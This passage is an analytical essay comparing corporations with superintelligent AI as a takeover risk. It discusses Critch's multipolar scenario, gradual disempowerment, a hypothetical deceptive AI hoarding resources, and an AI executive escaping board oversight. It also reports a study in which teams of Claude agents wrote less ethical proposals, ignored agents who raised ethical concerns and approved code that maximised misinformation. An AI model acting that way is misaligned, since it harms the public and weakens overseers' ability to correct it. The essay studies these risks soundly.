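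A corporation that hires more people also has to get them to understand each other and work together. According to Arbital, an AI could add copies of itself that would cooperate perfectly. One reader commenting on *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case*, a copy of Grace's essay posted on another forum, argues that employees' interests conflict more as a company grows, that employees can usually prevent seriously objectionable acts, and that large conspiracies eventually leak.

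These safeguards are weaker than they seem, as DuPont's long silence and Wells Fargo's sales practices show. Employees may be much more willing to stop a plan that would kill them too, but no corporate case has been a good test of this.

We also don't know whether AI systems will have the advantages on Arbital's list. Anyone can copy software, but two copies working for rival companies might have opposite instructions. An AI that can improve itself may do so slowly, and as Grace points out, we can find a feedback loop without knowing how fast it runs.

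How fast an AI can think and improve itself affects whether it would have rivals. Corporations face other corporations of similar size, as well as governments and public opinion. Arbital describes an AI project that leads its nearest competitor by two months. If the AI improved fast enough, it might turn that lead into an overwhelming advantage. If improvement is slower, many AI systems may reach similar levels together and restrain each other. A soldier with modern weapons could defeat far more people than a swordsman could, but other soldiers have modern weapons too, so he would need to persuade many of them to join him before he could take over a country. Copies of the same AI might trust each other more easily than conspirators in an army do.

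### Governments and the law

Governments may be a better comparison than corporations, because the most powerful ones are larger and stronger than any company. Several have nuclear weapons and have apparently come close to using them on some occasions. Some governments have seized great power and brought disaster to millions of people. If Grace had replaced "superhuman AI system" with "government", her readers might have found the conclusion much less absurd.

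Corporations may even owe their good record to governments, which would not let a company keep a nuclear arsenal and would probably restrain one that threatened to rival them. The East India Company, a British trading company, shows what a corporation can do where nobody restrains it. By the early nineteenth century it had an army of about 200,000 and ruled much of India. The British government took over its territories in 1858. The company employed only a tiny fraction of the people it ruled, which counts against the claim that corporations are too small to take control of anything important.

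One objection is that governments and corporations have different motives, since governments should protect their citizens while corporations need only serve their shareholders. But this difference makes the record of governments more worrying, because organisations that exist to protect people have done so much harm. On the other hand, no government has ruled the whole world or lasted forever. The essay *Precedents for the Unprecedented* widens the comparison by pairing thirteen ways superintelligent AI could go wrong with concrete precedents.

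If corporations are safe because stronger institutions restrain them, their record reassures us only about AI that such institutions can also restrain. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) explains the problem in terms of contracts. Earlier researchers had treated badly designed AI as a principal–agent problem and suggested that better contracts would produce better behaviour. But a contract needs a third party that can enforce it. Courts can do this when one party is a corporation, but there may be nobody who can when one party is an AI stronger than every human institution.

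*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) notes that human law has dealt for centuries with systemic harm from corporations and governments, which it describes as entities with superhuman capabilities. But it warns that AI agents could obey every existing law and still do great harm. Billions of them might make rapid decisions that are each harmless but destructive together. Lawmakers wrote those laws for people and human organisations, which act more slowly and in smaller numbers.

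*How to Count AIs* takes a more hopeful view of using the corporate form. It proposes that AI agents own property through special corporations, so that authorities can see what they acquire, confiscate it and dissolve corporations that misbehave. It acknowledges that a deceptive AI might behave well until it had enough resources to stop, and that owning property would help it get them. It replies that without such corporations, an AI with bad goals would still seek resources, but in less visible ways. That is a good reason to put AIs' property on public record, but confiscation works only while the courts are more powerful than the AI.

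### Writing the differences into the argument

Grace anticipates many of these replies, including that corporations consist of people who can restrain them, and that corporations aren't intelligent or coherent enough to be dangerous. If these differences matter, she says, the original argument should mention them, so that it applies to AI and not to corporations.

One critic thinks Grace's challenge is unfair, because writers on AI risk have discussed the differences between AI and corporations at length and she left them out of her outline. But the challenge is useful even if every difference is real, because answering it requires saying which differences the danger depends on. Suppose AI has an 80% chance of gaining each of three advantages over corporations (far greater speed, cooperative copies, and freedom from equal rivals), and that the three chances are independent. The chance that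 AI meets the conditions for catastrophe is then about 51% if all three are required and about 99% if any one is enough. A list of differences like Arbital's doesn't show which calculation is closer to the truth.

The same kind of objection applies to other arguments about AI. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* discusses the argument that human values may themselves be bad for the future. It lists the counterargument that this concern applies to anything that empowers people, and so does not show that AI is unusually dangerous.

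Arbital accuses people on both sides of misusing the comparison. Some conclude that superintelligent AI would be no more dangerous than corporations, as if having a precedent made it harmless. Others call corporations the real danger without first showing that superintelligent AI is either harmless or very unlikely. Grace makes neither mistake. She concludes that it is reasonable to worry about AI, but doesn't see how anyone could be confident that it will end in catastrophe.

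### Corporations as a warning

More recent writers have used the comparison to argue that AI is dangerous. *Companies as proto ASI* (artificial superintelligence) describes every large company as proof that a system can be more capable than any individual and still not serve human well-being. Its examples include Volkswagen's cheating in emissions tests and Purdue Pharma's failure to disclose that the painkiller OxyContin was addictive. It says that most people who work for such companies want to treat others well, but that the companies still do harm. It describes its own argument as hand-wavy and most useful for explaining AI risk to relatives.

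The essay *Future AI Overlords vs. Present Corporate Greed* (2025) calls our failure to align corporations with the public good a "live demonstration" that we can't solve alignment problems. Examples like Volkswagen and Purdue support the second premise, that powerful systems can have goals that conflict with ours. But both companies were caught, which is some evidence against the third.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on the risks of incremental AI development, cites Leggett's description of corporations as "machines that enforce a singleness of purpose". Leggett adds that where regulation is weak, the law can oblige corporations to harm people for their shareholders' benefit. Both claims go too far, because courts give directors wide discretion, and a firm that charges one price in every store or hardly bids in a profitable auction is not pursuing profit single-mindedly. Corporations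 can do serious harm without being as purposeful as Leggett suggests, which is a reason to doubt that only a near-perfect maximiser could be dangerous.

### What lasting goals would add

If a corporation's objective can outlast its officers, an artificial system can keep pursuing a goal after the people who chose it have left. This would count against the view that such systems can only have their operators' goals, and so give some support to the first premise. But the premise doesn't depend much on the comparison with corporations, since engineers can try to build AI systems that pursue goals directly.

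If corporations have lasting goals, our survival is also stronger evidence about what makes an artificial agent catastrophic. Suppose we are comparing two theories. The goals-only theory is that an agent needs only a lasting goal that conflicts with ours, and the goals-and-power theory is that it must also be able to overpower everyone else. Suppose we initially consider the theories equally likely, and estimate that if corporations have such goals and the goals-only theory is true, we had only a 10% chance of surviving until now.

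If we are certain that corporations have goals that outlast their officers, our survival lowers the probability of the goals-only theory from 50% to 9%. If we are 30% sure, the probability falls only to 42%, since corporations may have been harmless just because they lacked the right kind of goal. Showing that corporate goals last would therefore strengthen Grace's objection to an argument based on goals alone. It would do little to weaken the goals-and-power theory, which most people who reply to her hold.

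A goal can also last a long time without being long-term. A company could pursue next quarter's earnings for a century under twenty chief executives and never plan more than three months ahead. Grace argues that an agent needs long-term goals to have much reason to take over the world, since someone who cares most about winning a timed chess game shouldn't spend the time accumulating resources. Her critics reply that an AI might be able to take over within a year, so goals that extend only a few years would be dangerous enough. Evidence from corporations can't settle this, because no corporation has ever been able to take over the world that quickly.

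A goal that lasts does not necessarily resist change. Wells Fargo gave up its sales targets soon after it settled with regulators. If it had hidden the targets from its own board or moved its business abroad to keep them, it would have behaved more like the AI in the risk arguments. We have mostly lived with corporations that outsiders can correct, so that experience gives us little reason to feel safe with an AI that would prevent us from correcting it.

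## Does the answer change when AI systems do the officers' work?

Outsiders can correct a corporation partly because people inside it refuse orders, pass on documents or leave. If AI systems take over the work of officers and staff, these safeguards may disappear.

A refusal matters only if the company can't easily give the job to someone else, but a leak needs just one person with the evidence. Suppose a harmful plan needs ten people, and each has an independent 20% chance of exposing it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. If ten copies of one AI model do the work instead, and all react the same way, the chance is only 20%. Copies with different instructions might react differently, which would put the chance somewhere in between.

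People can also block changes that would serve a company's mission. In 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman and then reinstated him, largely because the staff threatened to leave. A board whose staff were AI systems under its control would not have faced that threat.

### An experiment with AI organisations

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines how the behaviour of AI agents changes when they work as a team. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, and their main experiments used its Claude models. They gave 12 tasks to a single agent and to an "AI organisation", in which several agents built on the same model had different roles, exchanged messages and worked towards a common goal.

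In ten of the tasks, the organisation was a consultancy that wrote a proposal for a client. The researchers took these scenarios from enforcement actions by ten American federal agencies, so each problem had a profitable solution that a regulator had called illegal. One client was a regional bank that wanted to grow and raise its profit margins. Countrywide Financial had pursued the same aims through allegedly discriminatory lending, and paid more than $300 million to settle. The consultancy's managers, specialists and interns emailed one another, and a communication director wrote the final proposal. The single agent got a list of the same roles and simulated a discussion among them before writing its own proposal.

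Another AI model graded the proposals. For the business score, it used a rubric for consulting competitions, with criteria such as innovation, cost savings and how easily the client could act on the advice. For the ethics score, it used eight criteria, including dignity and freedom from discrimination, which the researchers adapted from the published constitution that Anthropic trains Claude to follow. A high ethics score therefore means a proposal follows Anthropic's own standard.

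In the other two tasks, the organisation was a software team. A project manager divided the work among coding agents, which had to approve one another's code. The program for one task had to choose the 50 news articles that would attract the most views, from a collection in which false stories tended to attract more views than true ones. Its ethics score depended on how much misinformation it recommended. The program for the other task decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. The program's business score depended on the average cost per patient, and its ethics score on how many cases of sepsis it missed.

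The table shows how far the organisations' scores were above or below those of single agents, on a scale from 0 to 1. Claude Opus 4.5 is the newer of the two models.

| | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.550 | −0.483 | +0.062 | −0.045 |
| News articles | +0.087 | −0.142 | +0.098 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis | +0.163 | −0.154 | +0.013 | −0.007 |

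With Opus 4.1, the organisations did better for the client and worse on ethics in every kind of task. Part of the ethics gap came from single agents more often refusing to write a proposal, since a refusal got a perfect ethics score. But leaving out refusals only reduced the gap from 2.92 to 2.27 points on the original seven-point scale. When the client wanted to expand a social media business, for example, single agents that wrote a proposal averaged 6.53 for ethics, and organisations averaged 3.41.

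The researchers also asked people to rate 74 of the proposals without knowing which came from an organisation. These raters also scored single agents higher, with an average of 0.72 compared with 0.38 for organisations. The AI grader's averages were 0.85 and 0.42, so it may have exaggerated the gap somewhat.

### Narrow tasks and ignored objections

After reading the agents' messages, Shen and colleagues proposed two causes. The first was the division of labour. Agents with broad roles in the consultancy raised ethical concerns, but those that only made financial projections or searched the web did their part without considering ethics. A single agent handled the whole problem and always discussed ethics explicitly. The news task showed a similar difference. In 30 of 50 attempts, single agents combined a language model's predictions with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for sensational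 headlines, while organisations usually relied on a language model alone.

The second cause was that agents who noticed a problem failed to correct the others. In the consultancy, colleagues ignored emails that raised ethical concerns and then stopped writing to the agents who had sent them. Deference had a similar effect in the software team. One agent devised a way of choosing articles that maximised misinformation and asked the agent responsible for ranking to approve it. That agent had written a more balanced method but approved the proposal anyway. Reviewers often just ran the existing tests and approved the work.

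The gap did not depend strongly on how the consultancy was organised, across 90 versions with between 3 and 16 agents and various chains of command. Changing the model mattered much more. With Opus 4.5, the gap nearly closed in the consultancy and sepsis tasks but did not shrink at all in the news task. OpenAI's models showed no consistent gap. GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even when it worked alone, and GPT-5-mini often failed to format its emails correctly, so its organisations were of little use to a client.

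The study included no human firms, so it can't show how often they behave this way. Its agents had no careers to protect, no fear of prison, and no time away from work to reflect on what they had done. But it shows that an organisation can behave worse than its members would alone, even if none of them is paid to. O'Reilly blames executives' stock options for their failure to restrain companies, and Wells Fargo's staff blamed the pressure of their targets. Dividing up the work could have caused some of the harm in human firms too.

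The result also resembles the case of the three directors and the recall, where the same people reach different decisions under different procedures. Opus 4.1's behaviour when working alone was a poor predictor of the consultancy's proposals. However, the clients set the goals, and each project ended when the proposal or program was finished. The experiment did not test whether an AI organisation would keep its objective after a change of managers or defend it against the people in charge.

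The ignored emails are the most worrying finding for anyone who relies on refusal as a safeguard. A human consultant whose colleagues stopped replying could still call a regulator, but these agents could only email other agents. However, the researchers could read every message afterwards, whereas the memo on DuPont's decisive meeting left out important findings. Complete records could partly replace leaks if someone outside the company had the right to read them.

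### When anyone can take any role

The people in a company may matter less if its market pushes everyone in the same direction. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, compares such a process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and he catches up. The group gets there even if different people lead at different times. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped develop the idea and comments online as tkgilbert, explains that roles such as producer and consumer account for the outcome better than the agents who fill them.

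In Critch's main example, a story about the future, technology companies sell software that recommends more profitable decisions, and managers find that it can do almost their whole job. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so it spreads through nearly every industry and replaces even some chief executives. Highly automated companies in construction, materials and utilities begin to trade mainly with one another, until together they need nothing from anyone else. Their boards can no longer tell whether the companies are serving people or just appeasing them. Eventually the companies use up resources that people need but machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

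In Critch's second version of the story, software replaces the engineers before the managers, and in his third, the banks automate themselves to keep up. Every version ends the same way because competition to produce more drives them all. He advises against treating this process as an agent, which he thinks would cause more confusion than it is worth. That seems right, because the car industry and its suppliers are a poor candidate for an agent. But within the story, each company's objective is stored in software that people trained when the boom began. That objective could outlast every human officer without help from staff who remember how things used to be done.

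Some readers object that if each company's software served its shareholders, it would tell them what was happening and look for a way to stop. One reply is that the shareholders might get less and less chance to respond. Suppose a board reviews 20 of its AI chief executive's decisions every week. The directors see every decision if the system makes 20 a week, but only 1% if competition leads them to let it make 2,000, even though it is obeying their instructions. Every board might prefer a slower pace but be unwilling to slow down alone.

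How long a slower company could survive depends on how much keeping people involved slows it down. In the earlier calculation of selection among firms, a group that grew by 9% a year instead of 10% still had about 45% of the capital after twenty years. If AI made all companies grow ten times as fast, and consulting people still slowed one group by a tenth, the two groups would grow by 90% and 100% a year, and the slower group's share after twenty years would be about 26%. That would be a serious loss of influence, but it would leave governments time to act. Critch suggests giving AI systems strong preferences against pushing people aside and reducing the competitive pressure on the companies that use them, and he regards the two as complementary.

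### Institutions that need people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and his colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people to function. People influence institutions deliberately, for example by voting, boycotting a company or going on strike, but also just by being necessary. A café sells the coffee people like because its customers have money, and most of them have money because somebody needs their work. In the United States, labour's share of national income has stayed at around 60% for over a century.

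If AI could do most of this work more cheaply, most income would no longer go to workers, and strikes would lose their force. A government that raised most of its revenue from taxes on AI companies would have less reason to care what its citizens wanted. Companies might first change in less visible ways, such as no longer training people for work they expected AI to do soon. Fewer people would then be able to do that work, which would make AI harder to refuse. Employers must also pay social security contributions and follow wage and safety rules when they hire a person, but they face few equivalent costs when they use an AI system.

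This argument would apply even if corporations had no goals of their own and pursued only what their owners and officers wanted, because it concerns why those people have had to take account of everyone else. History offers some support, since even brutal institutions have needed people to run them and have tended to collapse if they failed to meet basic human needs. But nobody has yet seen an institution that could do without people altogether. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume that AI progress will continue uninterrupted.

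### Can a company do without human officers?

Delaware law requires directors to be natural persons, as *How to Count AIs* notes, so an AI system cannot sit on the board of an ordinary Delaware corporation. A Hong Kong company appointed an algorithm to its board in 2014, but the appointment was symbolic. A human board can still let AI systems make many of the decisions officers used to make, but the directors remain legally responsible.

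British directors, for example, must use reasonable care, skill and diligence, and those who adopt an AI system without supervising it properly can't escape liability by saying they delegated the decision. But some company lawyers think directors could also breach their duties by refusing to use AI that would clearly have helped the company. Checking the system's advice takes knowledge and effort, and people tend to trust automated advice more than they should. A board might therefore keep its legal power over a company while approving almost everything its software recommended.

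*How to Count AIs* proposes an "algorithmic corporation", which people would own and AI systems would run. The owners would give an AI manager a secure digital certificate, and the company could make contracts or spend money only with it. The manager could grant limited permissions to other AI systems. Courts could then trace every action to a company with identifiable owners, who might be liable for harm they could reasonably have prevented.

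The proposal also predicts that these companies would develop stable goals. An AI manager needs money and computing power for almost any purpose, and it would lose them if it gave authority to a system with different goals. It would therefore have reason to test new systems, audit their work and share control only with those with the same goals. Companies whose managers did this badly would waste their resources and fail. In the long run, according to *How to Count AIs*, each surviving company's goals would generally match those of its senior AI managers.

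If that happened, an algorithmic corporation would come closer to defending its goals than most human corporations do. Human directors also choose successors who agree with them, but they retire and can't examine a candidate's mind. An AI manager might run for a long time and test its successor thousands of times. But the goals would still belong to the managers, so this is still the individualist view of corporations, with AI systems in place of people. The prediction also relies on competition to remove badly run companies, which can take decades if those companies are only less profitable than their rivals.

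### A shop with an AI manager

The best-documented attempt to let AI run a business is Andon Market, a small shop in San Francisco that opened in April 2026. SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents, told an agent called Luna to set up a shop for under $100,000 and make a profit. Luna, which ran on one of Anthropic's Claude models, reportedly made nearly all the decisions about the shop's design and stock. It advertised for staff, interviewed candidates by video call and hired two people.

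People still did a good deal of the work. Andon Labs signed the lease and helped with permits. It formally employs the staff, guarantees their pay and says it will step in when needed. Luna failed to tell candidates at the start of their interviews that their boss would be an AI, and mistakenly scheduled no one for the opening day. It also placed large, unnecessary orders, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*.

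Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna, the AI manager, dismissed an employee in August who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had forgotten the policy it had written and acted only after a reminder. A manager that forgets its own rules is poorly suited to keeping a company to its long-term goals.

The shop's official goal is profit, but its founders have a different one, which they could achieve even if the shop failed. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) says they are using the shop to find out what AI agents can and can't do, rather than to earn retail margins. The rent alone is $7,500 a month for three years, or $270,000. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except as a marketing tool for Andon Labs. By September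 it had no customers and was losing money fast, according to the headline of Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

The founders told KTVU that they would replace the shop's AI model whenever a better one came out. The shop will therefore change managers repeatedly while its instructions stay the same, which makes it a cleaner test of whether goals outlast officers than companies run by people usually are. But if the shop keeps trying to make a profit, the simplest explanation will be that the same owners keep telling each new model to do so.

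Andon Labs has also put an AI agent called Mona in charge of a café in Stockholm, with a lease, a budget and full authority over its operations. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) gives a more favourable account of the café's first two weeks. But a new café with an unusual manager attracts curious visitors, so early sales are weak evidence of how well the agent runs it.

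### Whose act is it?

Some legal scholars argue that if we can hold a corporation responsible, we can hold an AI system responsible too. In *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, Bhargava and Velasquez (2019) reject this reasoning because a corporation acts only through people, while an AI agent acts by itself. Punishing a company may lead its shareholders to supervise the managers more closely, but an AI agent has no members who could respond. A fine may also hurt a company's innocent employees, such as its cleaners, whereas punishing a computer chip raises no such concern about fairness.

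Bhargava and Velasquez give the example of a racist programmer who writes software that approves mortgages. The software goes on making the same decisions after he abandons his racist beliefs. But they think a racist group would change if all its members changed their minds, because the members would begin to remove its racist policies.

The contrast is less sharp than they suggest. The insurer's staff kept applying the flood-plain rule after everyone had forgotten the reason for it, and a bank's staff could apply an unfair lending rule in the same way without holding racist beliefs. Also, not every AI system acts as a single agent. In Shen and colleagues' consultancy, the final proposal depended on which agents had been left out of the emails. But the mortgage example does show how AI could make a corporation's conduct more durable, because a bank that used that software could keep the same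 lending policy even after replacing every officer and employee. Rewriting a program may be easier than changing a culture, but someone first has to find out what the program is doing.

### Human owners, courts and customers

People could keep a great deal of power over a company even if AI did most of its work. Customers can refuse to buy, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy. They can also exploit an AI manager. According to Slashdot, an AI-run vending machine went bankrupt after journalists manipulated it into giving away all its stock. *Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that people might stay rich by owning capital or receiving money from the government, but predicts that they will still lose influence as AI systems make more of the decisions and control a growing share of the economy's resources.

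Courts can still fine a company, seize its property or dissolve it. But if an AI system planned a fraud that no director or senior manager knew about, it is unclear whose intention an English court would examine. According to Arbital, executives hold back because they fear prison. That would not apply to an AI system making the plan, but it would still apply to directors if the law held them responsible for failing to supervise the system.

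Owners might find an AI chief executive easier to control than a human one. They could replace it without a severance payment, and it would have no loyal colleagues to threaten a walkout, unless the company's other AI systems supported it. But they would need to know when to replace it. Wells Fargo's managers gave their board a figure for dismissals that was far too low, and a board that relied on one AI system both to run the company and to report on it would be even less likely to discover such an error.
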